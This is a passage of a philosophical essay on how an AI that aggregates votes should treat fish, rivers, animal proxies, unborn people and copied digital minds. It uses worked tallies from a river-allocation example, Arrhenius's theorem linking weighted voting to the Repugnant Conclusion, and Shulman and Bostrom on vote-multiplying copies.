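Direct standing can also lead an AI to count the same interest twice. If some of the 350 humans ranked the wild river first for the sake of the fish, their ballots already reflect the fish's interests, and giving the fish votes counts those interests again. To avoid this, an AI would have to ask people how they would rank the options if the fish were already represented.

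### Rivers, plants and ecosystems

Some philosophers and lawyers would extend representation beyond animals. Christopher Stone argued in 1972 that nature should have legal representation, and Tine Stein has proposed an ecological council to protect nature's interests. New Zealand has recognised Te Urewera, a large area of forest, as owning itself.

Alfonso Donoso argues that anything with relevant interests deserves representation, and that some non-humans have such interests. This works well for a cow, but it is unclear whether a river has interests at all. Drought can damage a forest and pollution can damage a river, but that doesn't show that they have interests, since rust can damage a car and nobody thinks a car should have a vote. Baum considers the case for non-sentient things weaker because, presumably, they can neither suffer nor enjoy anything.

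Ecosystems may be valuable in themselves, whether or not anything in them can feel. That would be a reason to protect them, but a vote is a poor way to do it. A river has no preferences, so its ballot would contain the views of whoever filled it in. It is also unclear whether the voter would be the river, each of its tributaries or every plant on its banks. If the river had one vote, it would make no difference, since the closest of the humans' three pairwise results has a margin of 100. The river's ballot would need the weight of more than 300 humans to make the wild river win, and whoever chose that weight would in effect be choosing the winner. A rule that the AI must always leave a minimum amount of water in the river would protect the ecosystem more reliably.

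### What an animal's behaviour reveals

Cows and frogs cannot answer questions about their preferences, but Baum notes that an AI could observe their behaviour or scan their brains. In a choice experiment, researchers give an animal access to two places that differ in, for example, temperature, and record where it spends its time. They can also measure how strongly it prefers one place by making that place harder to reach, for instance with a heavier door, and seeing when the animal gives up.

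Suppose that irrigating the farms would leave the river shallow but cool, and that the data centre would leave it deep but warm. Researchers could let the fish choose between a shallow, cool tank and a deep, warm one. If most fish chose the shallow tank, this would be some evidence that they would be better off with the farms. But the fish would have chosen between tanks, not policies. To rank the policies from that choice, researchers would have to forecast what each policy would do to the river, and a wrong forecast could count the fish as voting for the wrong policy.

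Such experiments also reveal only preferences about things the animal can sense at the time. A fish cannot show whether it would accept a worse summer now to prevent the river from drying up in ten years. And animals can want things that are bad for them, as when a dog eats chocolate that could kill it. Some defenders of votes for animals nevertheless assume that an animal's preferences match its interests.

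Baum points out that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they would have to build sweeping assumptions into any system that reads an animal's values from brain scans. Sentientist CEV would be harder still, because it requires working out what a squirrel would want if it could reflect. Moret admits that we currently have no idea what such preferences would look like, but he doesn't think this justifies excluding squirrels, since humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. Humans can at least recognise some of their present values in a prediction and object to the parts that seem wrong. Because squirrels can't do this, nobody could check whether the model had replaced their values with those of its programmers.

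### Voting on an animal's behalf

The philosopher Ioan-Radu Motoarcă proposes on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, that human representatives vote on behalf of animals. Representatives of pigs and chickens could vote on laws about farm conditions, for example. He argues that votes can cover many policies that nobody would think to include in a list of animal rights, such as subsidies for building more horse sheds. According to IFLScience, he would let the representatives vote on the size of chicken cages but not on bankruptcy reform.

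Motoarcă thinks animals' interests are fairly straightforward, and this is plausible for votes about cages. Votes on environmental policies are harder, and he suggests that proxies either abstain until scientists agree or use their best judgement. In the river example, which is one of these harder cases, if one expert panel decides how the fish would vote, it determines all 4,000 ballots, so its mistakes would not cancel out as those of 4,000 independent voters might.

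Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Demin Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, doubt that anyone could choose the right proxies for animals. Bullfighters in Portugal claim to be the true representatives of bulls, arguing that bulls feel excitement in the ring and fight by nature. Proxies have nothing left to decide if the law lists the interests they must defend, but industries can compete to define those interests if it doesn't. A majority would also tend to protect the animals it likes, so dogs would do better than pigs or rats. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan compare the arrangement to a committee of men voting on behalf of women, and recommend constitutional rights instead.

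The political theorist Robert Garner, in *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, explains why many advocates of animal rights would agree. A majority vote to allow painful experiments on people with red hair would not make the experiments acceptable, and someone who thinks that animals have basic rights will say the same about experiments on animals. Motoarcă grants that a vote could not make it right to hurt animals, but he defends proxy voting as better than nothing while most people remain indifferent to animal suffering.

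Rights protect animals from cruelty better than votes do, because we already know that pigs don't want to be in pain. Rights are less useful for deciding how to use the river's water. If every fish had a right not to lose its habitat, the AI could never irrigate the farms, even if people would starve without the crops. Most people who want fish to count would not go that far. They want the AI to weigh the fish's interests against human interests, so it needs to know how much weight to give each fish's interests.

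### How much a fish's vote should weigh

The most comprehensive attempt to compare species comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has published estimates of the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. An animal's welfare range is roughly the difference between the best and worst it can feel, relative to the same difference in humans.

Nobody can measure this distance directly. As *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* explains, researchers begin with a theory of what welfare is. They then choose observable signs of it, which may be cognitive, emotional, behavioural or neurological, and give more weight to those that are better evidence. Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare. It also assumes symmetry, meaning that pain can be as bad as pleasure can be good.

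Its median estimates are 0.056 for salmon and 0.089 for carp, on a scale where a human is 1. The salmon estimate has a 5th percentile of 0 and a 95th percentile of 0.513.

Suppose each human in the river example has one vote and each of the 4,000 fish has a vote of weight *w*. The fish rank the wild river (B) over the farms (A) over the data centre (C), so they add 4,000*w* votes to the option they prefer in each pairing. The wild river already beats the data centre among the humans. The farms trail the data centre by 100 human votes, so they overtake it when 4,000*w* exceeds 100, or *w* exceeds 0.025. The wild river trails the farms by 300 human votes and overtakes them when *w* exceeds 0.075.

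| Weight of each fish | A against B | A against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | A wins | C wins | None (cycle) |
| Between 0.025 and 0.075 | A wins | A wins | A |
| Above 0.075 | B wins | A wins | B |

If the fish are salmon and each has a weight of 0.056, they have 224 votes in total. The farms beat the wild river by 650 to 574 and the data centre by 674 to 550, so the AI irrigates the farms. If the fish are carp, they have 356 votes, and the wild river beats the farms by 706 to 650. The range of uncertainty for salmon alone covers all three rows of the table.

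Giving the salmon a small voting weight can leave them worse off than giving them no vote. Their votes help to elect the farms, which would destroy their habitat. Without those votes, the humans' majority preferences would have formed a cycle, and a tie-breaking rule might have chosen the wild river.

The result also depends on the fish's second choice, which is the hardest part of their ranking to infer. If salmon in fact prefer the data centre to the farms, the data centre beats the farms by 774 to 450 and the cycle returns. An error in the tank experiment could therefore determine whether there is a winner.

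The estimates are too uncertain to be used this way. Rethink Priorities suspects that salmon and carp score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less. Its researchers have discouraged people from using the figures where such precision matters. James Brobin thinks many readers have been too confident in them (*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, 2026). An AI could account for this uncertainty by counting the vote under many plausible weights and postponing any irreversible action if the winner kept changing.

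Doubt about whether fish are sentient adds to the uncertainty. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* puts the probability for salmon at 0.451 on average, with a range from 0.078 to 0.909. Suppose a designer would give a sentient fish a weight of 0.1. Multiplying this by 0.451, in line with Moret's suggestion, lowers the weight to about 0.045, and the winner changes from the wild river to the farms.

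Bob Fischer, who led the project, stresses that welfare ranges are not moral weights without further philosophical assumptions. One reason, especially important for voting, is that a welfare range describes how much a being could ever gain or lose, not its stake in a particular decision. A designer who wants votes in proportion to stakes would therefore need to multiply each being's welfare range by the share of it at stake. If a salmon has its whole range at stake in the loss of the river and a typical human has only a tenth, the salmon's weight relative to the human rises from 0.056 to 0.56, and the wild river wins easily.

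Small weights do not solve the problem of very numerous creatures either. Ants would have as many votes as all of humanity if each ant had a weight of only 0.0000004. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* finds that, if the method's assumptions extend to microorganisms, effects on them far exceed effects on humans and farmed animals. Fischer reportedly thinks the method does not apply to creatures as simple as silkworms, even though silkworms are among the 11 published species. An AI that used these weights would need a cut-off below which creatures did not count, and the choice of cut-off could matter more than all the estimates for creatures above it.

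### Beings more sophisticated than humans

If fish get small votes because their minds are simpler, then beings with more complex minds than ours should apparently get larger votes. Beings who exceeded humans on this scale by the same ratio as humans exceed salmon would each have about 18 votes for every human vote, so 57 of them could outvote 1,000 unanimous humans.

A defender of the weights can reply that they measure capacity for feeling, and that cognitive abilities count only as evidence of it. A brilliant being that felt very little would then get a small vote. This improves on weighting by intelligence, but humans may not have the greatest capacity for feeling either. Even among ordinary animals, the 95th-percentile weight for octopuses is 1.471, compared with 1 for humans.

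A designer could instead set the maximum weight at 1. Democracies already do something like this, since they don't give cleverer or more sensitive adults extra votes. But the designer would need a reason, other than being human, to put the maximum at the human level rather than at the level of another species, such as salmon.

The distinction between patients and agents offers a possible reason. People who make decisions together may owe each other equal votes as a matter of respect, however much their abilities differ. On this view, any being able to understand the decision and argue about it would get one vote, and the AI would weight the interests of other beings by how much they could gain or lose. Babies' interests would still count heavily, because they have much to gain or lose. Having a vote would no longer depend on being human, and no superior mind could claim 18 votes. But equal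 votes would not protect humans if the superior minds outnumbered them.

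## Votes for people who do not yet exist

The 4,000 fish in the river example are alive whichever option the AI chooses, but the 2,000 people who depend on the farms will exist only if it chooses irrigation. A proxy for a fish can compare the fish's life under one option with its life under another, while a proxy for one of these people has to compare a life with no life. These people are contingent, meaning that they exist under one of the two options being compared but not the other. A necessary person exists under both. Arrhenius, whose paper on the subject is in the collection on the boundary problem, defines these terms for pairs of options, so the same person can be necessary in one comparison and contingent in another.

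Over long periods, almost everyone's existence depends on earlier choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a choice between two economic policies, one of which would slightly raise living standards over the next century. The choice would change the details of people's lives, including whom they married and when they conceived their children. After three centuries, Parfit thought, nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. An AI that managed an economy would make choices of this kind constantly.

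A designer could avoid the problem by counting only living people. Baum thinks this would be a very consequential decision, because the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years and future generations could vastly outnumber us. People also tend to care less about the future than about the present. An AI that answered only to living voters might therefore help them use up natural resources and leave pollution for their descendants.

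### Guardian angels

The all-affected principle seems to give future people a say in today's decisions, but they are not here to exercise it. Arrhenius replies that proxies could vote on their behalf, as proxies might for living people who cannot vote themselves. In 1983, Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren had already suggested representing future generations.

The principle does not by itself require proxies. If it only defines a perfectly democratic decision as one in which people's influence matches their stakes, it may follow that no decision is perfectly democratic. Arrhenius therefore adds that decisions ought to be as democratic as possible, other things being equal, and that a decision comes closer to the ideal when everyone with something at stake has a representative. Together these claims imply that future people should have representatives whose influence is proportional to those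 people's stakes.

To find out what such representatives would do, Arrhenius imagines perfect ones. Each future person has a guardian angel who considers only that person's interests and votes for whichever option serves them best. This removes the practical problems of ignorant or dishonest proxies, but the guardian of a contingent person still needs to know whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and philosophers disagree about that. If it can, the guardian votes for a life worth living and against a life worse than nothing; otherwise the guardian is indifferent, because neither outcome is better for that person.

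### The theorem

Arrhenius shows that, on the affirmative answer, a vote by guardians and living people can rank options exactly as total utilitarianism does, by their total welfare. He calls this an informal theorem. It assumes that a person's relevant interests consist of her welfare, and it needs six further assumptions:

1. Everyone who can vote adequately has a vote weighted in proportion to her stake.
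2. Guardian angels vote for all future people, and for living people who cannot vote adequately, with weights in proportion to the stakes of those they represent.
3. A person's stake in a choice between two options is the size of the difference between her welfare under one and her welfare under the other. The welfare scale has a meaningful zero and allows comparisons between people.
4. If a person exists under only one of the options, her stake is her welfare under that option.
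5. Everyone who votes for herself votes for the option that is better for her.
6. Weighted majority rule decides between every pair of options.

To prove this, suppose a person's welfare is *a* under option A and *b* under option B, with 0 for an option under which she does not exist. She adds *a* − *b* votes to A if *a* is larger, or *b* − *a* votes to B if *b* is larger. Either way, she changes A's lead over B by *a* − *b*. Summed over everyone, these changes equal the total welfare under A minus the total under B, so A wins exactly when its total is higher.

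This also rules out majority cycles, because each option has a single total and the totals can be ranked from highest to lowest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, had already proved a similar result for a fixed population. They argue that cycles arise because people with little at stake can outvote people with much more at stake, which proportional weights prevent.

Arrhenius notes that people may vote for the general good, meaning the option with the higher total, instead of for themselves. The theorem still holds in that case, because any votes that change sides go to the option that was already winning.

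An AI that could measure everybody's stakes would still need to hold a vote among living people because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she favours. This argument doesn't work for the unborn. An AI can calculate a contingent person's stake only by estimating how good her life would be, and that estimate already determines how her guardian votes, so the election is just a way of describing a calculation of welfare.

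### How the unborn outvote everyone else

Suppose an AI must choose between two long-term plans. Under plan A, 1,000 future people will have very good lives, with a welfare of 100 each. Under plan B, 200,000 other people will have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. The 100 people alive now will each have a welfare of 90 under A and 10 under B.

| Group | Number | Stake of each | Votes for A | Votes for B |
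|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 100 | 80 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Future people under A | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Future people under B | 200,000 | 1 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 108,000 | 200,000 |

Plan B wins by 200,000 votes to 108,000, although every living person would lose most of their welfare. The margin of 92,000 votes equals the difference in total welfare between B (201,000) and A (109,000). However much the lives under A improved, a large enough number of barely worthwhile lives could still outvote them.

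Voting here leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius states it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* as the claim that for any population of people with very high positive welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. Present people's welfare of 10 under B is perhaps not "very low", but B would still win by 200,000 to 108,900 if it were only 1.

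Weighting votes by stake helps plan A, which would lose by 200,000 to 1,100 if each person had one vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (Torbjörn Tännsjö, 2007) makes a similar comparison between ten billion possible people with very happy lives and eleven billion others with lives barely worth living. Weighting the votes changes the winner from the eleven billion to the ten billion, but Tännsjö pointed out that a population with lives barely worth living would still win if it were large enough.

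The result also depends heavily on where the welfare scale has its zero. Moving the zero changes nothing for people who exist under both plans, because only the difference between their two scores matters, but a contingent person's whole score becomes votes. If a life scored at 0.5 were in fact only just worth living, each of the 200,000 contingent people would have a stake of 0.5 instead of 1, and plan B would have 100,000 votes to plan A's 107,500. An error of half a point on a scale that runs to 100 would reverse the decision, and nobody can come close to that precision in locating the point at which a life becomes worth living.

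### What to make of the result

Arrhenius allows two readings of the theorem. It may refute this way of representing future people, because an arrangement that lets them crowd out the influence of everyone now alive looks like the opposite of democracy. Lars Bergström has argued that democracy and the representation of future people are fundamentally at odds. Alternatively, the theorem may give us a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, since that conclusion follows partly from democratic ideas that many people find attractive.

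The new reason seems weak. If a person's votes equal her gain or loss in welfare, and coming into existence counts as a gain, then counting votes is the same as adding up welfare. Anyone who rejects total utilitarianism can reject one of those assumptions and remain a democrat. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion without creating a problem elsewhere, as three more plans show. The 1,000 people in the middle column will exist whichever plan the AI chooses.

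| Plan | Welfare of each of 1,000 necessary people | Welfare of each of 200,000 further people |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | They do not exist |
| Mixed | 101 | 0.1 |
| Large | 1 | 1 |

Mixed seems better than Small, because it benefits everyone who exists under Small and adds people whose lives are worth living. Large seems better than Mixed, because the same people share a higher total equally. It follows that Large is better than Small, even though everyone under Large has a life barely worth living. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, cites a 1989 proof by Ng that any plausible ranking must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of two conditions, Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism, which correspond roughly to the two steps from Small to Large.

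*In Defence of Repugnance* argues that people should give up their intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, because several factors may distort that intuition and the theories that avoid the conclusion have even stranger consequences. This is a serious argument for changing one's mind about ethics, but a much weaker one for building the conclusion into an AI that might act on it irreversibly, since most people share the intuition and the conclusion's defenders could be wrong.

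Giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version of the theorem allows, makes matters worse when applied to contingent people. If each person's stake is calculated from the square root of her welfare, plan B still has 200,000 votes in the first example, but plan A's support falls from 108,000 to about 10,600. The extra weight goes to people whose lives are barely worth living, and there are many more of them.

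Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, moves in the opposite direction. He treats a life worth living as a benefit to the person who has it, even if not existing would not have been worse for her. But he gives large benefits to individuals more weight than small benefits spread over vast populations, which could let plan A win. If each small benefit kept any fixed weight, however, a large enough population would still win, so the designer would need to limit the total weight of small benefits. Tännsjö thinks such adjustments do not belong in a vote meant only to combine interests, because they come from particular moral views.

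### If existence is neither better nor worse

If the answer is no, none of the future people in the first example has a stake, so only the 100 present people vote and plan A wins by 8,000 to 0.

The result of the river example also depends on whether existence can be better than non-existence. The table's votes for the 2,000 future people and the 6,000 digital minds rest on the assumption that it can, and that each group would prefer to exist. If existence cannot be better, both groups are indifferent and only the humans and fish decide. The wild river then beats the data centre, which had won narrowly. The river also won when only humans and fish could vote.

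Arrhenius observes that present people would probably "rule the world" under the negative answer, since most future people are contingent in some comparison. People who find the Repugnant Conclusion absurd may welcome that, but the negative answer also gives no weight to contingent people who would suffer terribly. Suppose a plan would give each of the 100 present people one extra unit of welfare and bring a million people into lives of constant agony. Their guardians would be indifferent, and the plan would pass by 100 votes to 0. That seems worse than anything the affirmative answer recommends.

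The negative answer also brings back majority cycles. Among the three plans above, Mixed beats Small by 1,000 to 0, because the 1,000 necessary people gain one unit each and nobody else has a stake. Large beats Mixed by 180,000 to 100,000, because the additional 200,000 people exist under both plans and therefore have votes. Small beats Large by 99,000 to 0, because the 200,000 are now contingent and lose their votes. Arrhenius concludes that this kind of vote ranks options by the total welfare of necessary people, but who is necessary depends on which two options the voters are comparing. The ranking is therefore reliable only for one pair at a time.

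*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer, 2024) takes a position between the two answers. Pummer holds that we have a moral reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, and that this reason can require us to act. On his view, the happiness in a life can make it permissible to create that life but never requires us to do so. A guardian who followed this view would oppose creating the million lives of agony without demanding the creation of the 200,000 barely worthwhile ones.

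Pummer's view would be difficult to turn into a voting rule. Almost every life contains some suffering, so guardians who could only vote against suffering would vote against almost every life, and an AI that followed them might prefer an empty planet. Pummer avoids this because happiness can make it permissible to create a life, but a ballot records only support and opposition, not permission. The closest simple rule would let guardians vote only against lives that are bad overall. It would block the plan that creates a million lives of agony and would choose plan A in the first example. It would still produce the cycle, because nobody under the three plans has a life that is bad overall.

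### Whether anyone needs to represent them

Tännsjö thinks that the attempt to give future people votes rests on a mistake. He argues that major political decisions do not affect, in the ordinary sense of the word, people who will live several generations from now. Almost none of them would exist if we decided differently, so our decision does not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The all-affected principle therefore gives them no claim to take part.

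Tännsjö's critics argued that people in the distant future, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in our not burying nuclear waste carelessly. He replied that each of them, if her life is worth living, must be glad that we buried the waste as we did, because otherwise she would not have been born. He agrees that careless disposal is wrong, but thinks it can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody. For such decisions, he would ask present voters to judge which option is morally right rather than try to combine everyone's interests.

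This view has the advantage that nobody has to count the votes of possible people. But it leaves future generations dependent on the conscience of present voters, much as giving votes only to humans leaves animals dependent on human sympathy. Tännsjö's argument also applies less well to small decisions, which he admits may affect particular future people. For example, someone who hides a can of poisoned food could harm a person who finds it generations later and who would have existed anyway. An AI makes many small decisions, and a designer could not assume that none of them harms a future person in this way.

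Another response is to give votes to future people as a group. Iñigo González-Ricoy's *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025) describes a proposal to assign rights to future human beings as a class, whichever individuals come to exist. It makes sense to say that whoever is alive in 2200 should have clean water, even though we cannot name any of them.

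If a representative votes for a class, somebody has to decide how many votes the representative casts. Suppose the AI gives the class a fixed block of 1,000 votes and weights each by the difference in average welfare between the two plans. Future people in the first example have an average welfare of 100 under A and 1 under B, so the block adds 99,000 votes to A, and B has no support. This rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by ignoring how many people there are. But it would also prefer one future person with a welfare of 100 to a billion people with 99, which is hard to defend.

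### Weaker kinds of representation

Existing proposals are much more modest than guardian angels. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* cites a book that surveys 33 institutions and policies, including age-weighted voting, which would typically give younger voters more weight because they will live with the results for longer. The center bases its own case for representing the future on a kind of cooperation across time, in which we should consider the interests of later generations because we would have wanted earlier ones to consider ours.

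Kavka and Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving some legislative seats for representatives of future people. Elsewhere, officials may investigate or advise but not vote. González-Ricoy reports that Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay have tried institutions of this general kind, and that the European Commission's president has appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness.

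All of these representatives face the objection that the people they speak for can neither appoint nor dismiss them. Tännsjö thinks this rules out real representation. González-Ricoy describes several weaker forms of representation that might withstand the objection. A court or an international body could recognise someone as a representative. Young people might stand in for the unborn because the two groups share some interests, and an independent expert might do so by acting as future people would in similar circumstances. Hyams (2022), in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, looks for representatives whom future generations could hypothetically accept.

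Anja Karnein worries that representatives will use future people to promote their own agendas, since nobody from the future can contradict them. An AI acting as proxy could do the same. It could favour any plan by predicting that the plan would create a large and contented population, and living people could not check the prediction in time. Future people will also want different things, so a single official speaking for all of them may hide disagreements that separate proxies would have revealed.

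Brighouse and Fleurbaey would trust the electorate as a whole to represent future generations. Arrhenius objects that they do not explain why it would be a suitable trustee, and the objection seems fair, since present voters often gain from policies that harm their descendants. Reserved seats would better protect future people without letting them outvote present people, because the number of seats stays the same however many people might exist. But the representatives in those seats would still have to decide between the 1,000 people under plan A and the 200,000 under plan B. Reserving seats limits the power of whoever makes that decision, which may be the most a voting system can do.

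Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, accepts that proxies may allow future generations to be included in decisions, but argues that those generations cannot have power over the rules for making them. For an AI, these rules include who has standing and how much each vote weighs. Designers can't consult future people about these choices, but they can build the system so that later generations can revise it.

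These disputes may not matter in many real decisions. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, all theories about the value of populations might recommend the same policy. An AI could test whether the disputes affect a decision by counting the guardians' votes under both answers about existence, and with several positions for the zero. If the same option won every time, the AI could go ahead with it. Plans A and B would fail this test, which would be a good reason to look for a third plan.

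### Which interests should count as stakes

So far, a person's stake has been measured by her welfare. Arrhenius thinks this may be the wrong measure even for people who are alive now, because of what philosophers call nosy preferences. Someone may be so disgusted by what his neighbours read, or by what they do in bed, that his welfare suffers. It still seems that he should have no power over them, but the theorem's rules would give him some. If each member of a couple had a stake of 50 in their private life and each of 10,000 strangers had a stake of 0.1 in stopping it, an AI following these rules would side with the strangers by 1,000 votes to 100.

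The remedy is to decide which interests are relevant and measure stakes only in those. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of social justice to decide, and they say that feeling strongly about an issue is typically not enough to justify extra power over it. Guardian angels would need the same guidance, because future people may also have nosy preferences about us. Our descendants might be embarrassed by our religion or diet, but that should not entitle them to vote on either.

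A better measure would not remove the Repugnant Conclusion by itself. Arrhenius points out that the theorem would still hold for any other measure that has a meaningful zero and allows comparisons between people, so the vote would maximise the total of that measure instead. He also suggests that being affected in different ways might justify different kinds of influence, such as a veto or a right to make proposals or join the discussion. A guardian might then be able to veto plans that would give someone a life worse than nothing, but not to vote for creating a life barely worth living.

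## AI systems and their copies as voters

The 6,000 digital minds in the river example are contingent, like the people who depend on the farms. Other digital minds may already be running when the vote is held, and an operator could make thousands more in an afternoon. The designer has to decide whether digital minds may vote, and how many votes a mind and its copies should have.

### Whether an AI system could qualify

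Under both the all-affected and all-subjected principles, whether a being should have a vote depends partly on how a decision bears on it. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg think AI systems could meet this condition under either principle, since governments already regulate them. They also reject the idea that only humans can belong to an electorate, because municipalities and corporations are members of some democratic associations. In their view, a voter must also have certain properties of its own, which differ between the two principles.

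The all-affected principle gives a vote only to entities with interests. The philosopher John Basl has argued that existing AI systems have thin interests because they are organised towards goals, much like plants. If such interests were enough for a vote, viruses would have one too. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg would therefore count only psychological interests, and they think the most plausible condition for having these is a capacity for conscious experience. A voter would then have to be a moral patient. They also consider a stricter condition, the ability to form and pursue a plan for one's life. But this would exclude children and people with intellectual disabilities, and would suggest that their interests deserve no political consideration.

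The all-subjected principle requires some kind of agency. On its weakest reading, a being is subject to the law if the legal system recognises it as a person. Legislatures can give that status to almost anything, and India and New Zealand have given it to rivers. Saudi Arabia has made a robot called Sophia a citizen, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for sophisticated AI. But the American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood in 2022 and 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same. If legal personhood were the test, an AI system's claim to vote would depend on where it was, not on anything about the system itself.

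A more demanding reading requires a voter to be able to obey the law and recognise its authority. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg expect AI systems to become able to obey, although a 2017 study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law found that vague and conflicting rules made this hard to ensure. Recognising the law's authority involves more than regular behaviour, which is all an outside observer sees when people avoid committing murder or jumping off tall buildings. Someone who obeys the law because it is the law also accepts that it has a right to direct them. This is a moral judgement, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are unsure whether any AI will ever be capable of it.

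An AI might meet only one of the conditions, for example by being conscious but unable to take part in politics, or by reasoning well about the law but feeling nothing. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg suggest that each principle may need both conditions. Defenders of the all-affected principle want votes to give people influence, which only an agent can use, and defenders of the all-subjected principle want to protect freedom, which only a patient can have.

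Requiring both makes sense for a parliament, but it seems too strict for a vote meant to protect interests, because it would exclude babies and fish. If consciousness is enough, the difficulty is finding evidence of it. A chatbot trained on human writing may describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its descriptions are weak evidence.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes two principles that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for minds that turn out to be conscious. Substrate non-discrimination means that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Ontogeny non-discrimination means that they also have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. Both principles apply directly to a faithful computer emulation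 of a human brain, but they give less guidance about other digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some of these might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by not building machines that have a claim to rights. This is sensible advice for a company that can't tell whether its next system will be conscious. But it works only if every other company takes the same care, and it doesn't help a designer decide what to do if conscious machines already exist.

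### How 601 copies outvote 1,000 humans

Suppose the owner of the data centre runs one conscious AI system, which ranks the data centre (C) first and is indifferent between the farms (A) and the wild river (B). The system votes alongside the 1,000 humans, and the data centre still loses to the wild river, by 800 votes to 201. The owner then makes 600 copies of the system, all with the same preferences as the original.

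| Digital minds favouring C | A against B | B against C | A against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650–350 | 800–201 | 450–551 | None (cycle) |
| 600 | 650–350 | 800–800 | 450–1,150 | None (B and C tie) |
| 601 | 650–350 | 800–801 | 450–1,151 | C |

The data centre wins although 800 of the 1,000 humans would rather leave the river wild. Copying works so well here because the other 200 already prefer the data centre. If all 1,000 opposed it, the owner would need 1,001 digital minds, which is only slightly harder.

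Giving each being one vote works reasonably well among humans because making a new voter takes nearly two decades and nobody can be sure how the child will vote. Copying an AI removes both the delay and the uncertainty. Shulman and Bostrom expect that population changes which would take humans centuries could happen among digital minds within a fraction of a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle the digital majority to political control, including control of welfare payments and the property system. Even if the digital minds were not hostile, they might vote for an equal basic income for every mind, and the payment could be enough for a digital mind but too little for a human to survive on.

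### One voter or many

Counting the 601 as separate voters assumes that each is a separate being. Shulman and Bostrom mention in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from.

Copies that do different work and talk to different people soon have different memories. Each can suffer while the others are content, so they seem as separate as identical twins, who each have a vote. But two copies that received exactly the same inputs and went through exactly the same states would be hard to distinguish from one mind running on two machines. If such copies had separate votes, an operator who ran every calculation twice to guard against hardware faults would unintentionally double the system's voting power.

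A designer could give a copy its own vote once it had diverged far enough from the original. But an operator could make copies diverge by giving each one a different book to read, so this rule would delay the 601 votes by only a few hours.

Whether the number of copies should matter also depends on why the designer holds a vote. If the aim is to pool judgements, copies add little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the aim is fairness, 601 separate beings have 601 sets of interests, and the ontogeny principle rules out discounting any of them on the grounds that a being began as a copy. An AI's owner can therefore exploit the fairness argument by making copies of it.

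### Fast minds and slow minds

A computer's clock runs millions of times faster than a human neuron fires. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They would use subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it, to measure how much a mind gains from a longer life. They do not discuss whether a faster mind should have more votes, but a designer who weights votes by how much each voter has at stake would have to consider it. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year. If the decision affects how it lives for that year, it could have as much at stake as 1,000 humans combined.

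Ignoring speed also gives a computer's owner an incentive to run more minds at a slower speed. Suppose a computer can run either one mind at full speed or 601 minds at 1/601 of that speed, leaving aside the extra memory they would need. Under one being, one vote, the owner can get 601 votes instead of one by running the slow minds. Weighting votes by subjective time removes this incentive, since the 601 slow minds together have the same weight as the fast one.

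But weighting votes by subjective time lets people buy votes. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would, at first, require about twice as much hardware. A person with twice as many computers would therefore control roughly twice as many votes, whether by running more minds or by running them faster.

### Sharing, delaying and discounting votes

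Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging any restriction on digital minds by whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One such change would require people who duplicate themselves to share their own voting power with their duplicates.

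If the original AI system and its 600 copies share one vote, the data centre gets 201 votes to the wild river's 800, and the humans' cycle returns. Sharing a vote seems fair on the day of the copying, but less fair after 50 years, when a copy that has lived its own life still has 1/601 of a vote because of a choice it did not make. Human children get their own votes as adults instead of dividing their parents' votes among themselves.

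Vote sharing also creates new ways to cheat. Someone who stole a copy of a mind and ran it 600 times would reduce the victim's vote to 1/601. If the shares of deleted copies went to the remaining copies, an owner could delete those that disagreed and concentrate the vote in the rest. A company could also avoid vote sharing by separately training 601 new minds that all favoured the data centre, since they would not be copies of an original.

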